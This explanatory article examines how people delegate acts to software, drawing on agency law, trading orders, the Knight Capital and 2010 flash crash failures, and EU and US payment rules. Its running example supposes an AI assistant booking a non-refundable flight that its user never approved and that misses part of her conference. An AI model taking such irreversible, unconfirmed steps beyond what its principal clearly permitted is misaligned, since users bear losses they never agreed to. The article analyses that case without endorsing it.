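# Delegating Action to Software: User Intent and Authorisation

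## What it means to delegate an act to software

Delegating an act to software means arranging in advance for a program to do something on a person's behalf, such as paying a bill, selling shares or buying a ticket. The person gives an instruction and the program acts on it later, usually without asking again. Banks and stockbrokers have long offered such arrangements, but instructions can now leave more for the program to decide. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that for most of the history of computing a user specified an action and the system executed it, whereas software built on large language models can accept a goal and work out the steps.

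The principal is the person or organisation for whom the software acts. User intent is what the principal wants done. Authorisation is the principal's permission for an act, including its limits, and its scope is the range of acts it covers. A fixed instruction is a rule, set in advance, that determines what the software does for each input. An adaptive agent is software that receives a goal, plans, chooses its own steps and revises them as results come in.

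"Agent" also has an older meaning in law, where it refers to someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Cheong and colleagues capitalise the legal term to distinguish the two meanings, and argue that today's AI agents do not qualify as Agents.

### Ana's three instructions

Ana is an imaginary customer whose bank holds a standing order to pay £900 in rent on the first of each month. Her broker holds an order to sell 100 shares if the price falls to £50. She has also told an assistant, an adaptive agent that can pay on her behalf, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the conference on 12 to 14 May, up to £600." The assistant books non-refundable travel for £560, on a flight that lands after the opening session.

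| | Who chose the act? | Who chose the time? | Who chose the counterparty? | Who chose the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Ana | Ana | Ana, who named her landlord | Ana |
| Share sale | Ana | The market, under a condition that Ana set | The market, which supplies whatever buyer there is | Ana set the trigger; the market and the type of order settle the sale price |
| Lisbon trip | Ana chose the goal; the assistant chose the bookings | Ana gave the conference dates; the assistant chose the flight times and the moment of purchase | The assistant | Ana set the ceiling; the assistant accepted £560 without refund |

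Ana settled everything about the rent payment before the software ran. Her share order leaves the buyer and the time of sale to the market, but carrying it out takes no judgement because the price either reaches £50 or does not. When booking the Lisbon trip, the assistant made choices that a traveller would ordinarily make, including whether to accept a non-refundable fare, which Ana never mentioned. It is unclear whether the booking respects her words. The fare is under her ceiling and she gave no arrival time, but she did say that the trip was "for the conference", and arriving after the opening would mean missing part of it.

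### Wanting, permitting, proving and being bound

Somebody who buys a ticket at a counter normally wants the outcome, permits the purchase, shows who is paying and is bound by the sale, all at the same time. When the buyer delegates the purchase to software, some of these can happen without the others, and people then easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

A customer can authorise a payment without getting the outcome she wanted, as in the UK Supreme Court case *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). A fraudster posing as an official investigator had persuaded a couple to move their savings to "safe accounts". One of them, Fiona Philipp, went to her branch twice and instructed Barclays to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Each time the bank telephoned her to check, and she confirmed. She lost the money and sued, arguing that the bank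 should have held back if it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The court rejected this argument, holding that a bank must carry out a customer's clear instruction, whether or not the payment is wise, unless the contract expressly provides otherwise. It also rejected her argument, noted by the law firm DLA Piper (2023), that her instructions were invalid because they did not reflect her true intention.

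Mrs Philipp intended the transfers, though she did not want the money to end up where it did. She named the payee and the sum and then confirmed the payment, whereas Ana never saw her flight before the assistant paid for it. Nobody can point to a moment when Ana permitted that particular purchase. At most, she permitted a class of purchases that may include it.

Her words are an imperfect guide to the class. User intent can be fuller than an instruction, as when Ana wants to hear the opening session and does not think to mention it. It can also be narrower, since "up to £600" literally covers a two-day coach journey she would never accept. Banks faced this problem long before computers. In a 1920s case that the Supreme Court recounts, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the correct payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal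 thought the bank should have noticed the likely mistake and asked. The House of Lords found no breach on the facts, but did not question the principle that a bank must take reasonable care in interpreting its customer's instructions.

Authentication proves who gave an instruction but not what that person permitted. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, note that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital credential that gives it access to a service, and still lack authority for a specific request. British payment law makes the same distinction. Under regulation 75 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider's record that someone used the card or other payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. In Ana's case, the records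 would show that her own assistant paid with her own credentials, but not whether she had permitted it to buy a non-refundable £560 fare.

A user can state the limits on a permission in words, or a system can enforce them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, discuss an agent that buys a flight. Its user could type card details and a budget into the conversation, but the budget would then hold only as long as the model behaved reliably and nobody tricked it. They prefer to authorise the agent on specific booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit. A mandate is a recorded permission to make payments or purchases within stated limits. (Banking lawyers use the word for the terms on which a bank may carry out its customer's payment instructions.) A mandate with a £600 cap would have stopped the assistant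 from spending £620, but not from booking the late flight.

A person can be legally bound by an act they did not permit. Attribution is the legal rule that treats an act done through software as the act of a person. For acts done through human agents, courts applying the common law consider what authority the agent had, and they recognise two main kinds. Actual authority is the power an agent has because of what the principal told the agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, bases it on the agent's reasonable belief, when acting, about what the principal wishes. Apparent authority is the power an agent has towards outsiders because the principal led them to believe the agent had it. H2O's *Apparent Authority*, a page from an open law casebook, explains that it depends on the outsider's belief rather than the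 agent's.

The two diverged in an English case of 1904. Burnand had authority to underwrite guarantee policies for a group of principals. He used it to insure lenders against default by a company that he knew was insolvent and in which he had a financial interest. On the UK Supreme Court's reading, he had no actual authority to do this, but his principals were bound because they had put him in a position that usually carries such authority and the lenders had no reason to suspect him. An airline that sells a ticket to Ana's assistant is in a similar position to the lenders, except that it is dealing with a program. How far the rules for human agents extend to programs is in dispute.

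### Closed and open delegation

The terms for the difference between Ana's rent and her trip come from research on cooperation between software agents. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone introduced them in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). Computer scientists were defining agents as programs that perform tasks "on behalf of" someone, and Castelfranchi and Falcone thought this definition needed a theory of delegation. They restated the theory a year later in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*.

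On their account, a delegator A needs or wants an action by a delegate B and includes it in A's own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B x). The task x is a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the resulting state of the world. Delegating an action also delegates some result of it, and delegating a goal also delegates at least one action that produces it, though A may not know which one. When Ana asks for her trip, g is her presence at the conference and α is a purchase whose terms she has not seen.

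In closed delegation the principal specifies the details of an act and the delegate only executes it, whereas in open delegation the principal sets a goal and leaves the means to the delegate. Many tasks fall between the two. The rent order is closed. The share order is a conditional delegation of the form "if q then do x", and it is also closed because Ana specified both the condition and the act. If she had asked for the 100 shares to be sold "when the market turns bad", the act would still have been fixed, but the delegation would have been open because the delegate would have had to decide what counts as bad. The Lisbon instruction fixes the city, the dates and the ceiling but leaves the means open within those limits.

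People have good reason to leave details open when they delegate a task. Ana may want to save effort, but she also does not know which seats will be on sale when the assistant looks, or at what fare. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that a delegator often cannot specify a task fully, because doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge that the delegator lacks. But leaving details open makes the result less predictable, because a delegate that is better at solving problems and choosing between alternatives is also more likely to depart from exactly what the delegator expected.

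Some of these departures are attempts to help. A delegate gives literal help when it does exactly what the delegator asked, and critical help when it changes the plan to secure the result the delegator wanted. Suppose the only flight to reach Lisbon before the opening session cost £620. An assistant that bought it would have served Ana's purpose better but broken the only numerical limit she set.

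The theory of delegation does not settle whether she permitted that, because it describes how one party's act fits into another's plan. In the weakest form of delegation, A relies on something B was going to do anyway, without a request or an agreement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) starts from the 1998 theory but also requires delegation to assign authority and responsibility. It adds that tasks differ in how far they can be undone, and that irreversible ones, such as executing a trade, call for tighter control than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. By that measure, buying a non-refundable ticket calls for more caution than making a provisional reservation.

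English banking law makes a similar distinction. In *Philipp*, the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank's duty to use reasonable skill and care applies only to the extent that its contract leaves it latitude. If a customer instructs the bank to make a transfer without naming the method, the bank must choose one with care. If the instruction is clear and complete, the bank either complies or is in breach. Ana can therefore check her rent payment by comparing it with her instruction, but to judge the Lisbon booking she needs a standard for good choices.

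She also needs to know which choices she handed over. Under American agency law, a human agent's actual authority covers the acts that the principal names or implies, as well as acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. A casebook page from H2O gives the example of a mechanic whom a customer has asked to repair a car's brakes. Ordering the parts is plausibly incidental to the job, but opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology is not. Buying a non-refundable fare is more like ordering the parts, but it is not obviously necessary to anything Ana asked for.

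Computer systems have more trouble with such judgements than mechanics do. A request in ordinary language states a goal, but Surapani and colleagues observe that it does not give a machine a list of permitted operations, recipients and time limits to check. Security engineers traditionally follow the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry, as an open question, how to apply that principle to an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable" when it is deployed.

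### Five views and four questions

There are five competing views of what makes an act like the Lisbon booking authorised. On the first, software is a tool, so the booking is Ana's act, as if she had pressed the button herself. The second compares the assistant to a human agent with limited authority, so the booking is authorised if a reasonable delegate would have taken Ana to permit it. A third view, common in computer security, requires an explicit grant that a machine can check. If the only recorded conditions were the destination, the dates and the £600 cap, the booking passes. On the fourth, authorisation depends on what the user meant, so a flight that misses the opening session may be unauthorised whatever its price. The fifth and most cautious view requires separate approval for each consequential act, so the assistant should have shown Ana the flight before paying.

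The views differ on four questions. The first is whose state of mind counts and when, which could be Ana's when she typed the request or somebody's when the assistant paid. The second is whether permission to pursue a goal covers the steps the software picks. The third is whether Ana can authorise software to act inside another company's service, such as an airline's website, if that company objects. The fourth is who bears the loss, £560 in Ana's case, when a purchase was within the permission but the principal did not want it.

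## How trading orders carry out an investor's instruction

Ana's order to sell 100 shares if the price falls to £50 requires no judgement from her broker's software. The result can still surprise her, because brokers offer several kinds of order that fit those words. *Understanding Order Types* describes the common ones. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, updated this investor bulletin in August 2026.

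### Market, limit, stop and stop-limit orders

With a market order, the investor asks the broker to buy or sell at the best available price. The trade generally happens immediately, but nobody guarantees the price. Parts of a large order may go through at worse prices as the best offers run out.

With a limit order, the investor sets the lowest price at which she will sell or the highest at which she will buy. This protects her from a bad price, but the trade may never happen. It would also be the wrong order for Ana. If she placed a limit order to sell at £50 while the share stood at £52, the broker would sell straight away, because £52 is above her minimum.

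A stop order stays inactive until the share reaches the investor's chosen stop price, and then becomes a market order. The stop price only triggers the order, and she may receive a much lower price. A stop-limit order has the same kind of trigger but becomes a limit order, with a limit that she sets separately.

Suppose Ana owns 100 shares that close at £52, the company announces bad news overnight, and trading opens at £44. If she has placed a stop order at £50, the fall triggers it and the broker sells near £44, so she receives about £4,400 rather than the £5,000 she may have expected. If she has instead placed a stop-limit order with a stop at £50 and a limit at £49, the fall triggers it, but the broker may sell only at £49 or more, and nobody will pay that. She keeps the shares unless the price climbs back to £49 while the order is open. If the price falls to £30, she will have lost far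 more than she would have with the stop order.

The order might also have lapsed before the price fell. An order is normally good only for the day the investor enters it, unless she specifies otherwise. Ana would have needed a "good-til-canceled" order to keep her instruction active until the next morning.

The broker followed her instruction exactly in both cases, so whether her intention was carried out depends on why she chose £50. If she wanted to sell once the share began to fall, only the stop order achieved that, though at a painfully low price. If she was unwilling to sell for less than £49, only the stop-limit order did what she wanted. She may well have wanted both to get out and to get about £50, but no order could have given her both after an overnight fall like this one, because there was no buyer at £50. When she picks an order type, she decides in advance which of the two she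 will give up if she cannot have both, even if she does not realise it.

The trigger also needs to be defined, because some firms and trading venues use the last sale price and others use quoted prices. The same stop order could therefore take effect at one broker and not at another. A brief dip is enough to trigger the order, so Ana's shares could be sold at £50 in the morning and be trading at £55 by lunch.

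In a trailing stop order, the stop price moves. If Ana sets it £2 below the market price when the share is at £52, the stop starts at £50. If the share climbs to £58, the stop rises to £56 and stays there when the share price falls. Ana never typed £56, but her instruction is still fixed, because it determines exactly one stop price for any sequence of market prices.

### Splitting a large order

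When a pension fund sells a million shares, its own selling can push the price down, a problem Ana does not have. Large investors used to give such orders to a broker who would "work" them. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how these investors now split an order into many pieces and route them to different venues. Programs called execution algorithms do the splitting. Traders call the original order the parent order and the pieces child orders.

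Some algorithms trade on a fixed schedule. To sell 120,000 shares in two hours, a program can sell 1,000 a minute regardless of market activity. Others follow the market's trading volume, on the reasoning that a busy market can absorb more shares. Each minute, the program sells a percentage, chosen by the investor, of the number of shares that changed hands in the previous minute, until the parent order is complete. At 10%, it sells 5,000 shares after a minute in which 50,000 changed hands, and 500 after a minute in which 5,000 did. The investor can add other conditions, such as a lowest acceptable price.

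The investor decides what to sell and how much, and the algorithm sets the timing and size of each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the EU's financial markets, counts this as algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) applies the term whenever software determines an order's timing, price, quantity or any other parameter, but not when it only routes the order to a venue. The term still applies if a trader approves each order before it goes out, because the software has set the parameter.

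### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group sold futures with an algorithm that adjusted its selling to trading volume and had no limit on price or time. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the flash crash that followed. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

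The group wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The group set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and started it at 2:32 p.m., when worries about European debt had already driven prices down and buyers were becoming scarce.

High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, were probably among the first buyers, but they soon began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. Much of the volume soon came from high-frequency traders passing contracts to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holdings. High volume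 no longer meant there were plenty of buyers, but the program had no other signal to use.

The E-Mini lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. The program kept selling until about 2:51, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same group needed more than five hours to trade its first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, time and volume.

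Stop orders like Ana's worsened a separate crisis in individual shares. Falling prices triggered many small investors' stop-loss orders while traders who normally stood ready to buy had paused their systems or withdrawn. Some shares sold for a penny because the orders were matched with "stub quotes", which dealers post far from the market price to meet an obligation to keep quoting. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, cancelled all of the more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from their level at 2:40. If an investor's stop order sold at half the earlier price, the sale stood. The test was the size of the price move, so nobody had to establish what either party had meant. Courts in Singapore later faced that question over the Quoine trades.

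The fault in the sell programme was in the instruction. The software sold the quantity the group had asked for, by the rule the group had chosen, and the group got its hedge, but the rule was a bad one for a market short of buyers. The rule does not explain the whole crash. By 2:45 the programme had sold about 35,000 contracts, while net sales by all longer-term sellers came to more than 80,000. Many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which the official report did not name. The firm said that it had not intentionally disrupted the markets, which could be true of a seller that intended every sale it made.

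### Knight Capital's unwanted orders

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that turned parent orders into child orders, sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to old code.

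Knight had rewritten part of the router so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter had stopped the function from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check the work.

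Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally review such messages. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the other seven servers, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those as well.

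In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. They left Knight owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions.

The customers' instructions were sound, and judged against them, the fault lay in the execution. But the eighth server ran the code installed on it exactly as written, and Knight had left that code there. Knight still owned the extra trades and bore the loss, although nobody had wanted or permitted those trades in any ordinary sense.

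### When a broker needs written authority

American rules for human brokers distinguish between carrying out an order and making investment choices for the customer. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* bars a broker from using discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has first authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account often for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's resources.

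As an exception, the rule lets a broker choose the time and price of a trade without written authority when the customer has ordered the purchase or sale of a definite amount of a specified security. This discretion lasts until the end of the business day unless the customer extends it in a specific written instruction, signed and dated, although certain institutional orders can run longer. The broker must note any use of this discretion on the order ticket.

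Under this rule, Ana could phone her broker and say "sell my 100 shares today, whenever you think best" without signing anything. She would have to give written authority for "sell whatever looks weakest", because the broker would be choosing the security and the amount. Her Lisbon request looks more like the second instruction, since she specified neither the flight nor the hotel. The analogy is limited, because the rule governs brokerage firms and their staff and requires the customer to name an individual, and a program is not an individual.

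FINRA's exception treats time and price as details of execution. They usually are for a small order, but in 2010 the fund group itself had chosen the security and the amount, and the damage came from how fast the program sold and at what prices. Rule 3260 protects customers from brokers who exceed the permission they were given, so a different sort of rule is needed to protect the market when a permitted order goes wrong.

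### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that give customers access through their systems. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past preset credit or capital limits, and to screen out apparent errors, such as duplicate orders or orders of an abnormal price or size. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still lists the rule.

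Knight was subject to Rule 15c3-5 when its router failed. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but had not linked that account to any automatic block on new orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. The router did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. The rule does not name a kill switch among its required controls, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

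The EU's rules are more specific. ESMA lists five controls that firms engaged in algorithmic trading must normally apply before an order goes out:

- price collars, which block orders outside set price bounds
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume for an order
- a maximum number of messages to the trading venue
- throttles on how often a strategy can repeat automatically

A "hard block" stops any order that breaches one of these limits, and a trader must not be able to override it alone or evade it by splitting the order. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks" that warn the trader at lower thresholds. Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time. The firm can respond to an alert by using its "kill functionality", which cancels its outstanding orders in an emergency.

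ESMA's 2026 briefing is not binding and does not change these rules. It followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets and a 2024 review that found firms' practices often diverged and were not always robust. The briefing expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order to catch loops in the algorithm, a check that closely fits the Knight failure. It also says that firms using machine learning to generate trading signals, which conventional software then acts on, should take the risks of those signals into account when setting their limits and consider retesting after they retrain a model. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

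Comparing child orders with the parent order comes closest to testing a trade against what the customer asked for, because the customer's order states a quantity. This check would probably have stopped Knight's router early. It would not have stopped the 2010 programme, which stayed within its quantity. A price collar might also have failed to stop that programme if its bounds moved down with the market. Ana's sale at £44 would very likely pass all these controls because it is a small order at the market price.

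## How standing orders and direct debits carry a payer's consent

A trading order specifies a number of shares, but many households authorise payments without specifying an amount. A customer who signs up with a gas supplier in June does not know what she will owe in January, so she lets the supplier take whatever she is billed. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written rules for cases where the amount is unexpectedly large.

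### Four ways to permit a payment in advance

Ana pays her rent by standing order, and her landlord only receives the money. She pays for gas by direct debit, which means she has given the supplier permission to collect what she owes from her bank. A music service keeps her card details on file and charges the card whenever her subscription renews. Payment firms call this a merchant-initiated transaction.

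The fourth arrangement, the variable recurring payment, is newer. It relies on open banking, which lets a regulated firm instruct a customer's bank to make payments from her account. Ana might agree to caps of £150 per payment and £300 a month. The firm could then make payments within those caps without asking her each time, and the bank would refuse any payment that would exceed them.

| | Who fixes the amount? | Who fixes the date? | Who fixes the payee? | Who starts each payment? |
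|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Payer | Payer | Payer | Payer's bank, on her instruction |
| Direct debit | Payee | Payee | Payer | Payee |
| Stored card | Merchant, under its agreement with the payer | Merchant, under the same agreement | Payer | Merchant |
| Variable recurring payment | Payment firm, or the business billing through it, up to the payer's caps | The same firm or business, within the period the payer allowed | Payer | Payment firm, on the payer's behalf |

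The payer chooses the payee in all four arrangements. She gives up control of the amount and the date in three of them, and only the variable recurring payment must have an upper limit.

The customer's rights depend heavily on who starts the payment, so the legal definitions distinguish payments on that basis. The EU is preparing a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of its current payments law, and the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the text that negotiators settled. It treats a standing order as a credit transfer, a category that includes a series of payments that the payer's bank makes on the payer's instruction. In a direct debit, the payee initiates the payment on the basis of a mandate, defined as a permission that the payer gives to the payee. The definition does not require a limit on the amount.

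### When a payment counts as authorised

The current EU law is *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually known as the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2. Britain put it into national law through the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Under Article 64 of the directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. She must consent in the form agreed with her own payment provider, usually her bank or card issuer. She can give her consent through the payee, as Ana did when she filled in the gas supplier's direct debit form.

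Consent to a series of payments lasts until the payer withdraws it. If Ana cancels her permission in December and the supplier collects in January anyway, the January payment is unauthorised. Her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and she has up to 13 months to report it.

Article 64 is little help to a customer who gets an unexpectedly large bill and has not cancelled her direct debit. Her permission covered whatever she owed, so a £400 debit is authorised just as an £80 debit would be. Articles 76 and 77 deal with this situation by providing refunds for some authorised payments.

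### A gas bill that jumps from £80 to £400

Suppose the gas supplier has collected about £80 a month from Ana for a year, and in January it collects £400. Article 76 applies to payments "initiated by or through a payee" and sets two conditions for a refund. First, the permission must not have specified the exact amount, and Ana's did not. Second, the amount must exceed what she could reasonably have expected, given her previous spending pattern, her contract with the bank and the relevant circumstances.

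Twelve bills of £80 are good evidence that £400 was unexpected. But if she paid £380 last January, her spending pattern counts against her, and if she has just moved to a larger house, the circumstances might too. The bank can require her to prove that she meets both conditions. Because the test is what she could reasonably have expected, proving that she never looked at her old bills and was surprised does not help her.

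Article 77 gives her eight weeks from the date of the debit to request a refund. The bank then has ten business days either to refund her or to justify its refusal and tell her where she can complain. A successful claim returns the full £400, including the £80 she would have paid without objection. The refund reverses the payment but does not cancel the debt, so if she did use £400 of gas, she still owes the supplier £400.

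For direct debits in euros, PSD2 gives the payer an unconditional right to a refund within the same eight weeks, so a customer in Lisbon would not have to prove that the bill was unexpected. Ana's debit is in sterling, so she would rely on the two conditions, which British law also contains, and on the banking industry's Direct Debit Guarantee, which promises a refund when the supplier or the bank has made an error.

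A bank can also exclude the refund right in its contract with a customer if she gave her consent directly to the bank and, where applicable, had information about the coming payment at least four weeks before it was due. The reasoning is that a customer who has seen the amount in time can object before the money is taken.

If she had instead set up a standing order for £80, her bank would have sent £80 towards the same £400 bill and she would have owed the remaining £320. With a stored card, the supplier would have charged the full £400 and she would have had only the conditional refund right. With a variable recurring payment capped at £150, the bank would have refused the £400 payment, and the supplier would have had to contact her. If she had set the cap at £500 to be safe, the payment would have gone through, and she would probably have had no right to a refund under Article 76 because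 the order would have come from a firm acting for her rather than from the supplier.

### The American rules

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It has special rules for "preauthorized" transfers, set out in eCFR's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers*. Wolters Kluwer's compliance guide *Preauthorized Transfers to a Consumer's Account (Direct Deposits)* describes these as transfers that the consumer authorised in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals. A monthly gas bill payment is one example.

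The consumer must give permission in writing and sign it or authenticate it in a similar way. Whoever obtains the permission must give her a copy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, accepts electronic signatures and security codes in its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, provided that the process shows both the consumer's identity and her assent. The terms must also be clear and readily understandable, and a payee cannot sign for a consumer who has agreed only over the telephone.

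If a payment will differ from the previous one, the payee or the bank must send written notice of the amount and date at least ten days beforehand. The consumer can stop the payment by telling her bank, orally or in writing, at least three business days before the scheduled date. Suppose an American customer's gas bill makes the same fivefold jump and the debit is due on Friday 29 January. The notice must go out by Tuesday 19 January, and she can stop the payment until Tuesday 26 January, so she has a week to act, minus the time the letter takes to arrive.

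Ana may have agreed to be notified only of amounts outside a set range. The CFPB says that the range must be one she could anticipate, and gives the example of a gas bill, for which the range might run from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter one. Under that rule, if Ana's bills normally run from £40 to £140, she must receive notice of a £400 bill. If she paid £400 last winter, the supplier could properly include that figure in the range and collect the money without notifying her.

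These safeguards depend on the supplier. If it fails to send the notice, the bank is not responsible under the commentary, and the consumer may learn about the £400 from her statement. Section 1005.10 has no equivalent of the European refund for a payment that was authorised but unexpectedly large. She can still prevent a repetition by telling the bank that her permission is no longer valid. The bank must then block all future payments of that kind from the supplier, though it may ask her to confirm this in writing within 14 days.

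### Vaguer permission, stronger protection

European and American law both generally give a payer more protection later if she fixes fewer details when she gives permission. Ana fixed every detail of her rent payment, and she has no special right to the money back if she regrets it. She fixed almost nothing about her gas payments except who would receive them. European law compensates mainly by letting her reverse a payment after she sees it, and American law mainly by letting her see the amount beforehand and stop the payment. Her original consent is real under both, but she gave it without knowing the amount, and the later right lets her respond once she knows it.

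Stored cards do not fit the pattern well. The music service can change the amount just as the gas supplier can, yet PSD2 gives the customer a weaker refund right than for a direct debit. Consumer and business groups argued over this difference while the EU was negotiating its new Regulation. The European Commission and the Council of the EU, representing member states' governments, wanted to extend the unconditional refund to merchant-initiated transactions. The European Parliament wanted to limit it to direct debits.

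The European consumer organisation BEUC argued for the refund in a letter to a member of the Parliament, *Protecting consumers in ‘Merchant Initiated Transactions’ by maintaining the unconditional refund right* (2025). It said that customers cannot tell the two kinds of payment apart and lose the same control in both. One of its examples was a streaming service that moves subscribers to a more expensive plan with audiobooks unless they opt out. BEUC said that customers find the conditions in Article 76 extremely difficult to prove because merchants can point to a broad initial permission. Customers can also ask for a chargeback, in which the card company reverses a payment, but BEUC pointed out that chargebacks depend on the card schemes' own rules and are not a legal right.

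The retail association EuroCommerce (2025) replied, in a joint statement with other industry groups, that cardholders can already dispute such payments and that an unconditional refund would undermine legal certainty and sustainable business models. A subscriber could listen to music for eight weeks and then reclaim the fee. But a gas customer who pays by euro direct debit can already do much the same after heating her home, leaving the supplier to pursue her for the debt. BEUC has the better argument about consent, since the payer permits equally little in both arrangements. The merchants are concerned about which side should have to pursue the other for money when a bill is genuine, and the answer may reasonably differ between a utility with a long-term customer and an online shop with a one-time buyer.

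### Where the new EU Regulation stands

The Regulation is not yet law. Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the agreed text by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted it by 27 votes to none on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* by the payments practitioner Berryman (2026). Parliament still had to hold its second reading before the Regulation could be signed and published, though the committee's chair had said she would recommend accepting the text unamended. The rules will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to an Italian news-agency report, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*. If the EU publishes the Regulation early in 2027, the rules will start to apply in the second half of 2028. PSD2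 governs payments until then.

Britain has left the EU, so the Regulation will not bind it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a separate framework for finance carried out by AI agents. The framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### Why an agent's purchase fits neither category

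Ana had asked her assistant to buy her trip, but she had not seen the purchase when it paid £560. The airline did not start the payment. Payments are classed as payer-initiated or merchant-initiated, and neither category clearly covers one where a third party picks the merchant, the amount and the time.

PSD2 does not define a merchant-initiated transaction, but the new Regulation does. The payer must have given the payee a mandate to place payment orders, under an agreement between them for products or services, and the payments must not need "a specific action of the payer" to trigger them. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, applies this definition to a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" and concludes that the purchase does not meet it. The customer's request triggered the payment, and she normally gives her mandate to the agent rather than the merchant. Grabowski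 and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, also conclude that agent payments are not equivalent to merchant-initiated ones.

A merchant-initiated payment can go ahead without strong customer authentication, the two-part identity check that European banks apply to most electronic payments, so it would be convenient for developers if agent purchases counted as merchant-initiated. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a note from the law firm Ashurst, suggests that some of them could. Berryman leaves open one way to do this, in which the customer gives a standing mandate directly to the merchant. That might suit an agent that manages a regular coffee delivery from one shop. It would be little use for the Lisbon trip, because Ana would have needed an agreement with every airline and hotel the assistant might choose.

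The payer-initiated category fits better. The Regulation defines a payer as someone who "places or allows" a payment order, and it covers orders that someone else places on the payer's behalf. Ana plausibly allowed this one. But the rules for payer-initiated payments are written for a person who knows which payment she is making. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) that no current British or EU rule explicitly addresses authentication started by something other than a human.

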